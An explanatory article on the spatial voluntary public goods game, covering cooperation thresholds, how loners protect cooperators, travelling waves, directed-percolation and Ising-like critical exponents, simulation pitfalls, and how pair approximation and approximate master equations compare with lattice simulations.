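Under these payoffs, a cooperator outscores a neighbouring defector only if its group contains more than 5/r more cooperators than the defector's group. For any r between 2.5 and 5, this means at least two more. In a game without noise or a cost of switching, changing r within that interval would have no effect, because the same player would win every comparison.

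*Approximate master equations for the spatial public goods game* (Takiguchi and Nemoto, 2026) confirms this for a related compulsory game. The players also have four neighbours, get their payoff from a single game and use the same copying rule without τ, but they are on a random network instead of a lattice. Without noise, cooperators survive above r = 2.5. As the noise grows, this threshold rises towards 5.

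Because imitation is noisy, a player's chance of copying a neighbour depends on how much more that neighbour earns. Two adjacent defectors inside a block of cooperators each earn 1 − r/5 more than the cooperators bordering them. At r = 3 the difference is 0.4, and a cooperator that compares its payoff with a defector's copies the defector with probability 0.95, so the pair grows quickly. At r = 4.526 the payoff difference is 0.095 and the probability is 0.49. The difference equals the cost of switching, τ, at r = 4.5, close to the compulsory threshold. This may be a coincidence, but it suggests that τ helps set the threshold, which simulations with a different τ could test.

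The compulsory game's threshold of 4.526 is high compared with the value of about 2.4 that Hauert and Szabó found for the same neighbourhood with a different copying rule. A high threshold leaves more room for loners to help, because cooperators do badly without them.

### The regimes of the voluntary game

With loners added and σ = 1, the outcomes are:

| r | Voluntary game | Compulsory game |
|---|---|---|
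| Below 2 | Loners only | Defectors only |
| 2 to 4.526 | All three strategies | Defectors only |
| 4.526 to 4.6005 | All three strategies | Cooperators and defectors |
| Above 4.6005 | Cooperators and defectors | Cooperators and defectors |

The entry threshold is r = 1 + σ. Below it, even members of a group of only cooperators earn less than a loner, though such values of r violate the condition that σ must be below r − 1. A cooperator surrounded by loners has no partners and also earns σ, but under this update rule players often copy neighbours with equal scores, so isolated cooperators disappear by chance. In later simulations by Hauert, players copied only neighbours who earned more, and a few isolated cooperators and defectors remained scattered among the loners.

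Just above r = 2, cooperators and loners each occupy about half the lattice and defectors are very rare. The defectors' share then grows in proportion to r − 2. As r rises further, defectors continue to increase and loners decline, while the cooperators' share changes much less. Loners die out at r = 4.6005.

A better return on contributions mainly benefits the players who don't contribute. The equilibrium of the well-mixed game moves in the same direction, and cyclic dominance can explain both results. In their 2005 article, Hauert and Szabó note that outside support for one strategy in such a cycle benefits its "predator", the strategy that displaces it. A higher r helps cooperators replace loners, which gives defectors more cooperators to exploit.

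Near r = 2, however, the lattice and the well-mixed population differ sharply. The well-mixed equilibrium is almost all loners, because cooperators need very small groups to break even. On the lattice, cooperators can do well in full groups because they sit next to one another.

The even split between cooperators and loners is easier to understand from the scores at r = 2.035, a value for which Szabó and Hauert show a picture of the lattice. Cooperators in a group without defectors earn 1.035, barely more than loners. A loner who compares with such a cooperator copies it with probability 0.34, and the reverse happens with probability 0.21, so cooperators advance slowly. According to EvoLudo, Hauert's online collection of simulations and tutorials, they would take over the lattice if there were no defectors at all. But a cooperator with one defector, one loner and two cooperators as neighbours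 earns only 0.53, and when it compares with the loner it almost always copies it. Loners can thus replace both defectors and the cooperators next to them, so a tiny share of defectors is enough to keep half the lattice out of the game. In the picture, small islands of defectors lie among large areas of cooperators and loners.

### How loners protect cooperators

The simplest form of protection is to remove defectors. In the worked update, the defector had one cooperating neighbour. If that cooperator's other three neighbours also cooperate, the cooperator's income rises from 1.4 to 2 when the defector becomes a loner. The defector switched because it copied a neighbour who was doing better, without any punishment or any action by the cooperator.

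The new loner then occupies a place on the edge of the cluster that a defector could have held, which matters most for exposed cooperators. At r = 3, a cooperator at the corner of a cluster, with two cooperating and two defecting neighbours, earns 0.8. It earns 2 if loners replace both defectors and 1.25 if they replace only one, which is still more than a loner earns.

Loners also protect cooperators by making groups smaller, even when the defectors stay. Suppose a cooperator and a defector are neighbours. The cooperator has one cooperating neighbour, and the defector's only cooperating neighbour is this cooperator. If all their other neighbours are defectors, the cooperator earns 0.2 and the defector 0.6. If loners replace two of those defectors in each group, both groups shrink to three participants and both players earn 1, so the defector loses its advantage even though neither group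 has gained a cooperator.

These effects help cooperators hold their ground. Equally important, loners give them somewhere to expand. At r = 3, a cooperator that sticks out into defectors' territory earns 0.2 and quickly disappears. One that sticks out into loners' territory plays with the one cooperator behind it and earns 2, twice as much as the loners around it, so they copy it nearly every time they compare payoffs. Cooperators can therefore keep losing territory to defectors and still survive, as long as loners take that territory from the defectors and cooperators take it back from the loners.

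### Travelling waves

This exchange of territory produces waves that move across the lattice. A band of cooperators advances into an area of loners, defectors follow and take over the rear of that band, and loners take over the rear of the defectors' band. *The Physics of Loners* describes the cooperators' wave the same way, with cooperators turning into defectors at one edge and loners turning into cooperators at the other. Eventually another wave of cooperators moves into the area the loners have retaken, so any one site tends to pass from loner to cooperator to defector and back to loner.

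The waves keep their direction because defectors do well only near cooperators. At r = 3, a defector with two cooperators, one defector and one loner as neighbours earns 1.5, which is more than a loner earns. With only one cooperator it earns 0.75, and with none it earns nothing, both less than a loner earns. Loners therefore replace defectors at the rear of the band, where few cooperators remain, and rarely at the front.

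In rock-paper-scissors, rock always beats scissors, but here a defector may earn more or less than the loner beside it, depending on its other neighbours, so the cycle is not built directly into the payoffs. Szabó and Fáth make this point about the two-player version in *Evolutionary games on graphs*, where the cyclic invasions arise at the boundaries between strategies and depend on clustering and copying. They also observe that the pattern keeps moving but has the same general character for a given set of payoffs.

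The appearance of the waves depends on the return, r. Near r = 2, the defectors form small islands. For r = 3.8, Hauert describes simulations from the "Red Queen" paper in which defectors typically surround clusters of cooperators, and loners surround the defectors. Occasionally, some cooperators break through the ring of defectors and spread into the loners' territory. Those simulations used a different update rule, but cooperators would also have died out under that rule without loners.

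A large lattice contains many waves at different stages. A strategy's rise in one area offsets its fall in another, so the shares of the three strategies in the whole population hardly change. *Cyclic dominance in evolutionary games* (2014), a review of such systems, contrasts these steady shares with the population-wide oscillations of the well-mixed game. Hauert adds that uncorrelated local oscillations prevent the large swings that can wipe out a strategy.

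In one of Hauert and Szabó's simulations of the two-player game, cooperation needed both the lattice and the option to stay out. With both, a population of a million players settled at about 27% cooperators, 23% defectors and 50% loners. With the same payoffs, a well-mixed population ended with only loners, and a lattice without loners ended with only defectors.

### Why loners outlast the need for them

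Between r = 4.526 and r = 4.6005, cooperators could survive without loners, but loners still persist. This interval is about 3% of the range in which all three strategies coexist.

We should expect some overlap of this kind. Just above the compulsory threshold, a population without loners consists almost entirely of defectors, most of whom have no cooperating neighbour and earn nothing. A loner among them earns 1, so defectors will copy it. Loners can therefore die out only at a higher r, where cooperators are common enough that loners no longer find such groups of defectors.

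The interval is narrow because cooperators multiply quickly once r passes 4.526, and because loners by then depend heavily on defectors with low payoffs. A defector next to a loner plays in a group of at most four. If it has even one cooperating neighbour, it earns at least r/4, which exceeds the loner's payoff of 1 when r is above 4. At r = 3, loners could still displace defectors with one cooperating neighbour. At r = 4.6, they displace almost exclusively defectors with none. Hauert and Szabó attribute the loners' extinction in the two-player game to defectors becoming too scarce to support them. In the group game, defectors can be plentiful when loners die out, and the extinction probably depends on how many defectors lack a cooperating neighbour.

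Even a few loners help cooperators. On a finite lattice, loners sometimes disappear by chance when r is a little below the loner-extinction threshold. According to EvoLudo, cooperators and defectors often continue to coexist afterwards, but with substantially fewer cooperators than when even a tiny fraction of loners was present. Loners therefore still increase the number of cooperators at values of r slightly above the compulsory threshold, where cooperators no longer need them to survive.

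### Persistence without stability

Szabó and Hauert conclude that volunteering is "incapable of stabilizing cooperation" but that it "efficiently prevents successful spreading of selfish behavior". The share of cooperators barely changes over time, but only the mixture of the three strategies is stable. Defectors can invade any cluster of cooperators they reach, so cooperation lasts only because new clusters form as old ones disappear. Over a long enough period, cooperation at any given site ends many times.

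Volunteering prevents defectors from taking over completely, but it keeps them rare only close to r = 2. Their share grows steadily with r until loners die out. If defectors did take over, nobody would contribute and the population could not recover.

The players' low incomes also limit this success. In their 2003 simulations with groups of five, seven and nine, Hauert and Szabó found that the average payoff stayed very close to the loner's income, σ, wherever all three strategies coexisted. They used a different copying rule and σ = 0.8, but the result resembles the exact result for well-mixed populations. If everyone had always cooperated at r = 2.5, each player would have earned 1.5, almost twice the loner's income.

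As the return r rises, loners die out first. Hauert and Szabó describe this as a free choice by the players to turn the voluntary game back into a compulsory one. Defectors survive until r rises further, so cooperation becomes secure only after the loners are gone.

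## How the simulations locate and classify the transitions

Szabó and Hauert put the loner-extinction threshold at r = 4.6005 ± 0.0005. They measured the share of loners at smaller values of r and fitted a curve that falls to zero at the threshold. The shape of this curve also helps to classify the transition. Waiting for the last loner to disappear would not give this precision, because loners are so rare near the threshold that chance often removes them too early.

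### Critical exponents

A phase transition is a change in the overall state of a system at a particular value of a parameter, as when water boils at 100 °C. In the lattice game, the parameter is r and the state is the set of strategies that survive. Hauert (2005), in *Public goods games*, distinguishes discontinuous transitions, where a strategy's share jumps, from continuous ones, where the share shrinks to zero with only a kink in the curve at the threshold.

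Close to a continuous transition at r_c, the share f of the vanishing strategy follows a power law:

f ≈ A · |r − r_c|^β

β is a critical exponent. Halving the distance to the threshold halves the share if β is 1, but only reduces it to 67% of its previous value if β is 0.58. With the smaller exponent, the strategy therefore remains fairly common until r is very close to the threshold, then drops sharply. On a graph with logarithmic axes, a power law is a straight line with slope β.

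Simulations also measure two other quantities:

- the fluctuations, χ: the variance of a strategy's share over time, multiplied by the number of players
- the correlation length, ξ: the distance over which players' strategies are related, which is roughly the size of the patches in the pattern

χ and ξ usually grow without limit as r approaches r_c, with χ growing as |r − r_c|^−γ and ξ as |r − r_c|^−ν.

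Changing the details of the model moves the threshold but usually leaves the exponents the same. In the compulsory game with four neighbours, cooperators need r above 4.526 under the 2002 rules. They need only 3.74 in the version that *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (2017) uses as its standard, where players sum their payoffs from all five games. Near either threshold, the pattern extends over distances much larger than a neighbourhood, and most details of the local rules stop affecting the exponents. Physicists place systems with the same exponents in one universality class, even if one system is a magnet and another a fluid.

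### Directed percolation

Directed percolation began as a model of water trickling down through porous rock in which each channel is open or blocked at random. If the downward direction stands for time, the same mathematics describes the spread of a disease that leaves no immunity. Infected sites infect their neighbours or recover, and the disease persists only if the infection rate is above a critical value. Once every site is healthy, the disease cannot return, so physicists call the all-healthy state an absorbing state.

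Just above the compulsory threshold, colonies of cooperators behave like the infection and defectors like the healthy sites. The colonies wander, split, merge or disappear, but none appears spontaneously. Hinrichsen (2000), in *Nonequilibrium Critical Phenomena and Phase Transitions into Absorbing States*, describes directed percolation using the same four events: particles move, produce offspring, merge and vanish. Merging keeps the density from growing indefinitely once births outnumber deaths. Szabó and Hauert concluded from the colonies' behaviour that the transition should belong to the directed percolation class.

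A more general argument leads to the same expectation. Hans-Karl Janssen and Peter Grassberger conjectured in the early 1980s that a model belongs to this class if it meets four conditions:

- It has a continuous transition into a single absorbing state.
- One positive quantity, such as the share of infected sites, describes the transition.
- Its rules act only over short distances.
- It has no special features, such as extra symmetries or randomness that is fixed in place.

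The compulsory game appears to meet all four conditions. In 2000, Hinrichsen called the conjecture unproven but well supported by numerical evidence, and *Recent advances in percolation theory and its applications* gave the same assessment in 2015.

The exponents are consistent with this classification. Hinrichsen lists β = 0.584 ± 0.004 for two-dimensional directed percolation, and *Universal scaling behavior of non-equilibrium phase transitions* gives 0.5834 ± 0.0030. For comparison, *Punish, but not too hard* (2010) reports two fits from a spatial public goods game in which some players punish defectors.

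| Transition | β |
|---|---|
| Cooperators vanish, compulsory game | 0.55 ± 0.03 |
| Loners vanish, voluntary game | 0.58 ± 0.03 |
| Public goods game with punishment | 0.595 ± 0.020 and 0.625 ± 0.025 |
| Directed percolation, two dimensions | 0.584 ± 0.004 |
| Linear decline | 1 |

Both 2002 values rule out a linear decline. The 0.55 is a little low, but a fitted exponent is very sensitive to the assumed threshold. If β were 0.584, two measurements at distances of 0.01 and 0.1 above the true threshold would give an estimate of 0.561 if the threshold were placed 0.001 too high, which is the stated uncertainty of 4.526.

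One exponent is limited evidence for a universality class, which Hinrichsen identifies by three exponents, for the density, the correlation length and the correlation time. At these two transitions, Szabó and Hauert give a value only for the density exponent, β, and add that the loners' fluctuations grow in a way consistent with a power law. Hauert later wrote that extensive simulations had also produced the correct exponents for fluctuations and correlation lengths, but he did not list the values.

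More precise measurements require much more computation. With the accepted exponents, moving ten times closer to the threshold makes the correlation length about 5.4 times as large and the settling time about 20 times as long. A lattice 5.4 times as wide has 29 times as many players, so the simulation needs nearly 600 times as much computation.

Some transitions are hard to classify. In a compulsory game with groups of five drawn from eight neighbours, Hauert found that defectors vanished above r = 3.65 and that their decline looked linear. He suspected that this transition also belonged to directed percolation, but that the power law would appear only very close to the threshold, where the simulations took a very long time to settle.

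### Loners on a changing background

Directed percolation is more surprising at the transition where loners vanish. When cooperators die out in the compulsory game, they leave a lattice of defectors that can no longer change. Loners leave behind a mixture of cooperators and defectors that keeps changing, so there is no single absorbing state and the game violates the first condition of the conjecture. In the disease analogy, loners are an infection spreading through a population in which each person's susceptibility keeps changing. Loners can spread where defectors have no cooperating neighbours, but a few steps later the same place may hold a cluster of cooperators.

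According to Hinrichsen, whether such variation changes the exponents depends on how it is distributed. If some places are permanently better for the infection than others, it can survive there long after it has died out elsewhere, and the usual power laws no longer hold. If conditions change over time but are the same everywhere at any one moment, the exponents vary with the strength of the changes. If conditions vary independently in both space and time, the variation acts like the randomness already present in directed percolation, and the exponents stay the same.

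The background of cooperators and defectors is closest to the last case. Szabó and Fáth explain that the loners' birth and death rates even out over large distances and long times. However, the rates at different sites are not completely independent, since neighbouring sites have related strategies. At r = 4.6005, the background is only 0.075 above the compulsory threshold, where its correlation length would become infinite. Its correlations are therefore probably quite long, though finite, and the rates should even out only on larger scales. Measurements too far from the loner-extinction threshold could therefore miss the true exponent.

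The measured 0.58 suggests that this was not a serious problem. Szabó and Hauert, in *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma games with optional participation*, the preprint of their two-player study, also assign the extinction of loners on the square lattice to directed percolation. (On random networks with the same number of neighbours, the decline is linear.)

Even if β is exactly that of directed percolation, the chance that a single loner founds a lasting population could follow a different exponent. In ordinary directed percolation, the chance that a single infected site starts a lasting epidemic vanishes with the same exponent as the density of infected sites, but Hinrichsen notes that the symmetry behind this equality fails for spreading on a fluctuating background.

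### The resemblance to a magnet

The transition at r = 1 + σ, which is 2 in these simulations, looks different. As r falls towards 2, the defectors' share falls linearly towards zero and their fluctuations stay constant, while the patches of cooperators and loners keep growing. Cooperators and loners each cover about half the lattice. Szabó and Hauert fitted γ = 1.72 to the fluctuations of both, and found that the correlation length grows as (r − 2)^−0.99, or very nearly 1/(r − 2).

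These numbers resemble those of the two-dimensional Ising model, the standard simple model of a magnet. Each site of a grid holds a small magnet that points up or down. Neighbours tend to align, and heat disturbs the alignment. Without an external magnetic field, half the magnets point each way on average above a critical temperature T_c. As the temperature T falls towards T_c, patches of aligned magnets grow. The correlation length grows as 1/(T − T_c) and the fluctuations as (T − T_c)^−7/4, and both exponents are exact.

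Of the two exponents, γ is the more informative. If the patches were independent blocks of width ξ, each occupied at random by cooperators or loners, the fluctuations would be proportional to ξ² and γ would be about 2. The evidence for the Ising model therefore depends largely on the difference between 1.72 and 2, and Szabó and Hauert give no uncertainty for either fitted exponent.

They considered whether the game might correspond exactly to the Ising model, with r acting as a magnetic field that favours cooperation and the noise K as temperature. They decided that a direct mapping seemed impossible because the game also depends on the loner's income, σ. The fitted exponents are also far from those the Ising model gives when a magnetic field weakens at the critical temperature, which are 14/15 for the fluctuations and 8/15 for the correlation length. The distance r − 2 instead behaves like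 a difference in temperature.

A more basic objection, from later theory, is that the lattice system is not in thermal equilibrium. In equilibrium, each change happens as often as its reverse, but sites on the lattice pass from loner to cooperator to defector and back to loner much more often than the other way round. *Evolutionary potential games on lattices* (2015) relates Ising-type models to potential games, in which a single function captures every player's incentive to switch. Cyclic dominance adds a component to the payoffs that no such function can represent, and this component drives the system away from equilibrium.

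This rules out an exact mapping, but two systems can share exponents without one. In the Ising model, up and down have equal shares because they are interchangeable, but cooperators and loners are not, and Szabó and Hauert call their equal frequencies a "curiosity". As a magnet cools past T_c, either direction can gradually become more common, whereas loners always take over when r falls below 2, and the cooperators' share drops from one half to zero.

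That drop appears to meet Hauert's definition of a discontinuous transition, although he wrote in 2005 that nobody had found one in spatial games. The 2017 review describes such transitions as common in models of cooperation, most of which have more strategies.

Nobody appears to have tested the Ising comparison since 2002. EvoLudo repeats the original fit. In *Mutation mitigates finite-size effects in spatial evolutionary games*, Shen, He and colleagues (2024) reran the voluntary game with the same settings but examined the shares of the strategies rather than the exponents. One test would be to repeat the fits for other values of σ. The threshold should move to 1 + σ, but the exponents should stay the same if the transition belongs to the Ising class.

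### When chance removes a strategy

Close to r = 2, a simulation on a small lattice can end in full cooperation when the correct result is that loners hold about half the sites. Defectors are so rare there that they can die out by chance, and cooperators then take over the lattice. This state looks stable, and running the simulation longer will not correct it, although a single new defector could start to spread.

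The lattice size needed to prevent this follows from Szabó and Hauert's measurements of the defectors' share and its fluctuations. On a lattice of M by M sites, the average number of defectors is proportional to M²(r − 2), but the typical size of its fluctuations is proportional to M. The average must be much larger than the fluctuations, so M(r − 2) must be large. Going from r = 2.02 to r = 2.01 requires a lattice twice as wide, with four times as many players. On a lattice of fixed size, a simulation is more likely to show full cooperation falsely as r is lowered towards 2.

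If the loners die out by chance near the other end of the range, the simulation instead underestimates cooperation, because cooperators then become fewer or, below the compulsory threshold, die out. It also puts the loner-extinction threshold too low.

Averaging many runs doesn't solve either problem, because the average mixes runs that lost a strategy with runs that kept all three. The simplest remedy is to use a larger lattice. In their two-player simulations, Szabó and Hauert usually used lattices 400 sites wide, but near the transitions they used widths of up to 800.

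The starting state can also change the result. A random start gives each strategy the same amount of space, but the 2017 review notes that this doesn't give them equal chances. Some combinations of strategies need time to form a lasting pattern, and one of their members may die out first. In the review's example, a game with punishers on a lattice 390 sites wide, only punishers survived from a random start. A prepared start with identical parameters led to the correct result, a lasting mixture of defectors, cooperators and punishers. The review also warns that the mixture of cooperators, defectors and loners can fluctuate so strongly that it needs a large population of its own.

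The preprint of the 2002 letter describes two ways to start more safely near r = 2:

- Begin at a higher r, where all three strategies are common, and lower it gradually. The waves are then already in place when defectors become rare.
- Fill the lattice with cooperators, except for a strip of defectors next to a strip of loners. The strips start a travelling wave immediately.

When several outcomes are possible, the review recommends letting each one settle in its own part of the lattice before removing the border between them. One example compared the mixture of cooperators, defectors and loners with another that included players who contribute only if their group has few enough defectors. After the two were kept apart for 20,000 Monte Carlo steps on a lattice 2,400 sites wide, the first mixture won at r = 2.80 and the second at r = 2.81. Each was stable on its own at both values, so a random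 start on a small lattice could easily have produced the wrong winner.

Shen and colleagues propose a remedy that needs less computation: letting players occasionally switch to a random strategy. Without these switches, they found errors near r = 2 and r = 4.6005 on lattices of 200 by 200 sites. With one random switch per million updates, the shares agreed with the results from large lattices. In a population of 40,000, that is one random switch in about 25 Monte Carlo steps, often enough to bring back a lost strategy fairly soon. They caution that the right rate depends on the size of the lattice and that the method may not always work, and they recommend trying several rates.

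Random switching is less suitable for measuring exponents. If lost strategies can reappear, there is no absorbing state and, as Hinrichsen notes, the transition disappears. A few loners will then remain even above the threshold. For directed percolation, the density at the threshold is proportional to the rate of spontaneous appearance raised to the power 0.27, so making random switches a thousand times rarer would reduce the density of loners there only about sixfold.

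## Approximations that track neighbouring pairs

The pair approximation replaces a lattice of up to 4 million players with five equations, which are much faster to solve than the simulation is to run. For the compulsory game of 2002, it predicts a cooperation threshold of r = 2.694, far below the simulated 4.526. For the voluntary game, however, it reproduces the shares of all three strategies well.

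### From pairs to equations

Let p(C,D) be the probability that a site holds a cooperator and a given neighbouring site holds a defector. Three strategies give nine such probabilities, but only six can differ because p(C,D) = p(D,C), and likewise for the other mixed pairs. All nine add up to 1, so five of those six determine the last. The cooperators' share of the population is p(C) = p(C,C) + p(C,D) + p(C,L).

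Whether one player copies another depends on more than those two players, because their scores depend on their other neighbours. Hauert and Szabó give the full derivation for cooperators and defectors. With loners, it runs as follows:

1. Estimate larger groups of sites from pairs. For three sites in a row, p(C,D,L) ≈ p(C,D) · p(D,L)/p(D). The division is necessary because both pair probabilities already include the defector in the middle.
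2. Extend this to the eight sites that matter when player x considers copying player y: the two players and the three other neighbours of each. The estimate is p(x,y), multiplied by p(x,s)/p(x) for each other neighbour s of x and by p(y,s)/p(y) for each other neighbour s of y.
3. For each of the 729 ways to fill the six outer sites, calculate both scores and the probability that x copies y.
4. Count how the pairs change if x does copy y. If a defector with two cooperators among its three other neighbours copies a cooperator, three pairs of neighbours become cooperator pairs.
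5. Add up all these changes, each weighted by its probability. The result is the rate at which each pair probability changes.

In their 2002 letter, Szabó and Hauert scored each player in a single game partly because this made the approximation easier. If players added up their scores from five games, step 3 would involve 16 outer sites, with about 43 million possible arrangements.

Szabó and Fáth describe two ways of solving the equations. The first starts from a random mixture and follows the probabilities through time until they settle or begin to repeat. The second searches directly for values at which the probabilities stay constant. It also finds unstable solutions, which a population would leave after the slightest disturbance.

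### What the estimate ignores

Step 1 assumes that, given a player's strategy, its neighbours' strategies are independent of one another. This is false on a square lattice, because short paths that bypass the player also connect its neighbours.

Suppose that half the players cooperate, half defect, and 80% of each player's neighbours have the same strategy as the player. Two cooperators, A and B, are side by side, and the site directly below A holds a defector. The pair approximation still gives the site below B an 80% chance of holding a cooperator, because it takes only B into account. But that site also borders the defector below A, which makes defection more likely by the same amount as B makes cooperation more likely, so the true chance should be closer to 50%.

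The four sites form a loop, and a square lattice contains many such loops. The approximation instead treats the network as a tree, where two neighbours of a player are connected only through that player.

### Why it overestimates cooperation without loners

Near the compulsory threshold, cooperators are so rare that the equations become short enough to solve by hand. A defector next to a cooperator almost never has a second cooperating neighbour in the approximation, so it earns r/5, or 0.54 at r = 2.69. The cooperator facing it has three other neighbours. In the solution, 60% of a cooperator's neighbours cooperate, which gives these proportions:

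| Cooperators among the three other neighbours | Share of cooperators facing a defector | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22% | 1.15 |
| 2 | 43% | 0.61 |
| 1 | 29% | 0.08 |
| 0 | 6% | −0.46 |

Cooperators in the first two rows earn more than the defector. At r ≈ 2.69 their gains balance the losses of the others, which agrees with the published threshold.

On a real lattice, a defector in the inner corner of an L-shaped colony borders two cooperators and earns 1.08, more than every cooperator in the table except those in the first row. The approximation leaves out these defectors when cooperators are rare, because a second cooperating neighbour would be there only by chance.

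Loops only partly explain the pair approximation's error. In the compulsory prisoner's dilemma, Hauert and Szabó measured the cost of cooperating as a fraction of its net benefit. Cooperators on the square lattice died out when this ratio exceeded 0.021, whereas the pair approximation put the limit at 0.290. Cooperators survived at higher ratios on random networks with few short loops, but the approximation still overestimated the limit because it cannot adequately describe the small clusters in which the last cooperators live. Szabó and Hauert likewise attribute the error in the public goods game to correlations among more than two sites.

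Tracking larger blocks of sites can improve the approximation. Szabó and Fáth show this for a compulsory prisoner's dilemma with K = 0.4, where b is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator and mutual cooperation yields 1. In simulations, cooperators disappeared at b = 1.0728. An approximation based on three-by-three blocks gave 1.0661. Two-by-two blocks came closer than pairs but wrongly predicted that the cooperators' share would drop suddenly to zero. No block of finite size reproduces the critical exponent of directed percolation.

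The computation also grows quickly with block size. With three strategies, a pair has 9 possible arrangements, a two-by-two block has 81 and a three-by-three block has 19,683.

### Why it works better with loners

Szabó and Fáth point out that the approximation tends to fail where a strategy is rare. A strategy is rare at the threshold in the compulsory game, but in the voluntary game all three strategies are fairly common over most of the range, and the cooperators' share changes little.

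The payoffs probably help too. A cooperator with no defecting neighbours earns r − 1 as long as at least one neighbour cooperates, whether it belongs to a compact block or a thin line. The shape of its cluster therefore matters less when it spreads among loners than when it competes with defectors, and cooperators in the voluntary game can lose ground to defectors without dying out.

Errors remain near the point where loners disappear. They are easiest to see in the two-player game, because Szabó and Hauert published both the approximate and simulated thresholds.

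### The voluntary prisoner's dilemma

In this game, each player plays separately with each of its four neighbours and adds up the four payoffs. The payoff to the player in each row is:

| | Against a cooperator | Against a defector | Against a loner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 1 | 0 | σ |
| Defector | b | 0 | σ |
| Loner | σ | σ | σ |

The temptation to defect, b, lies between 1 and 2. Szabó and Hauert set σ to 0.3 and the noise K to 0.1. They used the S-shaped copying rule from their group game but left out the cost of switching. A cooperator surrounded by cooperators earns 4, a defector surrounded by defectors earns 0, and a loner always earns 1.2.

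A player who meets a loner receives σ for that encounter, whereas in the group game loners make groups smaller. In a well-mixed population, cooperators therefore lose the advantage that brings them back in the group game. Cooperators and defectors meet the same mixture of partners, but defectors earn b − 1 more from each cooperator they meet, so they always have a higher average payoff. The population ends with only loners, whatever the value of b.

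To find out how fixed partners affect the game, Szabó and Hauert compared a square lattice with a random regular graph, in which every player also has four permanent partners, but chosen at random. In the random graph, two partners of the same player are very unlikely to be partners of each other, and short loops become rarer as the population grows.

| | Square lattice | Random regular graph | Pair approximation |
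|---|---|---|---|
| Loners survive above b = | 1.0262 | 1.0386 | 1.0485 |
| Shares oscillate above b = | no oscillations | 1.485 | 1.467 |
| Oscillations grow until a strategy dies out above b = | does not happen | about 1.82 | about 1.85 |

On both networks, cooperators and defectors coexist without loners at the lowest values of b. Above the first threshold, all three strategies coexist in steady proportions. On the lattice, this continues for all higher values of b. On the random graph, the proportions in the whole population begin to oscillate at b = 1.485, and they oscillate more widely as b increases. Szabó and Hauert simulated a lattice of 360,000 players and a random graph of 500,000 at b = 1.5, with otherwise identical settings. The proportions became steady on the lattice but cycled repeatedly on the graph.

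Above about 1.82, the swings on the random graph keep growing until one strategy disappears. A second then follows, because the first loss breaks the cycle. If cooperators go first, loners replace the defectors. If loners go first, defectors replace the cooperators. At b = 1.9, with a million players, about 87% of runs from random starts ended with loners only and about 13% with defectors only. (The preprint gives these percentages for b = 1.8, which is below its own threshold for extinction. The published article has 1.9, which is probably correct.)

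Cooperation therefore needs more than permanent partners when the temptation is high. On the lattice, players also live near their partners' partners, so a change takes a long time to reach distant areas, and waves in different places stay out of step. On a random graph with four partners each, a player can have up to 12 players two steps away and 36 three steps away, so about 12 steps are enough to reach a million players. On a square lattice of the same size, the average distance between players is 500 steps. The random graph has no distant areas where the cycle could remain at a different stage.

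### One prediction for two networks

The approximation gives the same answer for both networks because its equations include only the number of neighbours each player has, which is four in both. Its answer is much closer to the results on the random graph, where it predicts the oscillations, their approximate onset and, as Szabó and Hauert found, their size. This is expected because a large random graph looks like a tree around any one player, and the approximation leaves out less on a tree.

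Hauert and Szabó later repeated the comparison with payoffs that make an exploited cooperator lose something. The approximation again reproduced the onset and size of the oscillations on random graphs. It was less accurate about the cost ratio above which the oscillations drive strategies extinct, which was 0.263 in the simulations and 0.298 in the approximation.

For the lattice, the approximation gives reasonable average shares but wrongly predicts that they are unstable at high b. It fails in the same way for ordinary rock-paper-scissors on a square lattice. In simulations, each strategy settles at one third of the sites, but the pair approximation predicts oscillations that grow until a strategy is almost extinct. This is even further from the simulations than the theory for well-mixed populations, which predicts oscillations of constant size. Szabó and Fáth report that using blocks of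 two by two sites instead of pairs is enough to correct the error.

The approximation underestimates how strongly the strategies cluster. It predicts that 56% of neighbouring pairs play the same strategy, compared with 74% in the simulations. Strategies are correlated over a typical distance of 0.9 sites in the approximation and 2.8 sites in the simulations.

The pair approximation can wrongly predict a permanent cycle. In *Evolutionary games on networks with negative edge-based environmental feedback* (2026), which concerns a different game, it predicted a permanent cycle, but the oscillations in the simulations died down. The predicted and simulated oscillations had similar periods and looked much alike for the first couple of cycles, so a short simulation would have seemed to confirm the prediction.

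### Counting each player's neighbours

Approximate master equations, a more detailed method, track how many neighbours of each kind a player has. Takiguchi and Nemoto applied them to the spatial public goods game. For players with four neighbours, they followed the shares of players in ten categories: cooperators with 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 cooperating neighbours, and defectors with the same numbers. A player moves between categories when it or a neighbour changes strategy. The equations treat the player's own changes in detail and use average rates for its neighbours' changes.

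The pair approximation treats a cooperator's four neighbours as independent draws. If 60% of cooperators' neighbours cooperate, it predicts that 13% of cooperators have four cooperating neighbours and 3% have none. In real clusters, the number of cooperating neighbours can differ much more than this between players in the middle and players at the edge.

*Analytical Framework for the Approximate Master Equation* (Takiguchi and Hasegawa, 2026) identifies the resulting error for a class of two-strategy models. In a steady state of the pair approximation, switches to cooperation and to defection must balance within each group of players who have the same number of cooperating neighbours. This need not hold in a real population, where players might mostly start cooperating when they have few cooperating neighbours, gain more of them as a cluster grows, and switch back after defectors arrive.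 The shares can then stay constant although the switches don't balance within each group. The pair approximation rules this out, which introduces a systematic bias.

Takiguchi and Nemoto compared their equations with simulations of 100,000 players on a random regular graph, for many combinations of r and K. They call the results "mostly qualitatively consistent". The equations and simulations agree best without noise and with very strong noise, where they give the same thresholds.

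The equations also show that cooperators always die out when r is below 5/3, at any noise level. A cooperator facing a defector does best when it has three cooperating neighbours and the defector has no other cooperating neighbour. Its payoff then exceeds the defector's by 3r/5 − 1, which is positive only if r exceeds 5/3.

The agreement is worse at low noise near r = 4, where the simulations show a sharp boundary that the equations do not reproduce. Takiguchi and Nemoto attribute this to the finite size of the simulated population and the limited accuracy of the equations. The noise in the 2002 letter, K = 0.1, is also low.

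The equations and the simulations also disagree above r = 5 without noise. In this range, a lone defector outscores its neighbours and spreads to one of them, but two adjacent defectors earn less than the cooperators around them, so one switches back. These tiny clusters wander through the network and merge when they meet. In the simulations, the defectors' share falls in inverse proportion to time until only one cluster is left. The equations don't show this decline, because in an infinite tree-like network many of the clusters never meet.

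Wang, Li and Wang (2023) also found, in *High-Accuracy Approximation of Evolutionary Pairwise Games on Complex Networks*, that master equations are more accurate than pair approximation for pairwise games and need much less computation than simulation. They tested the prisoner's dilemma and a related game on regular networks and on networks where a few players have very many neighbours.

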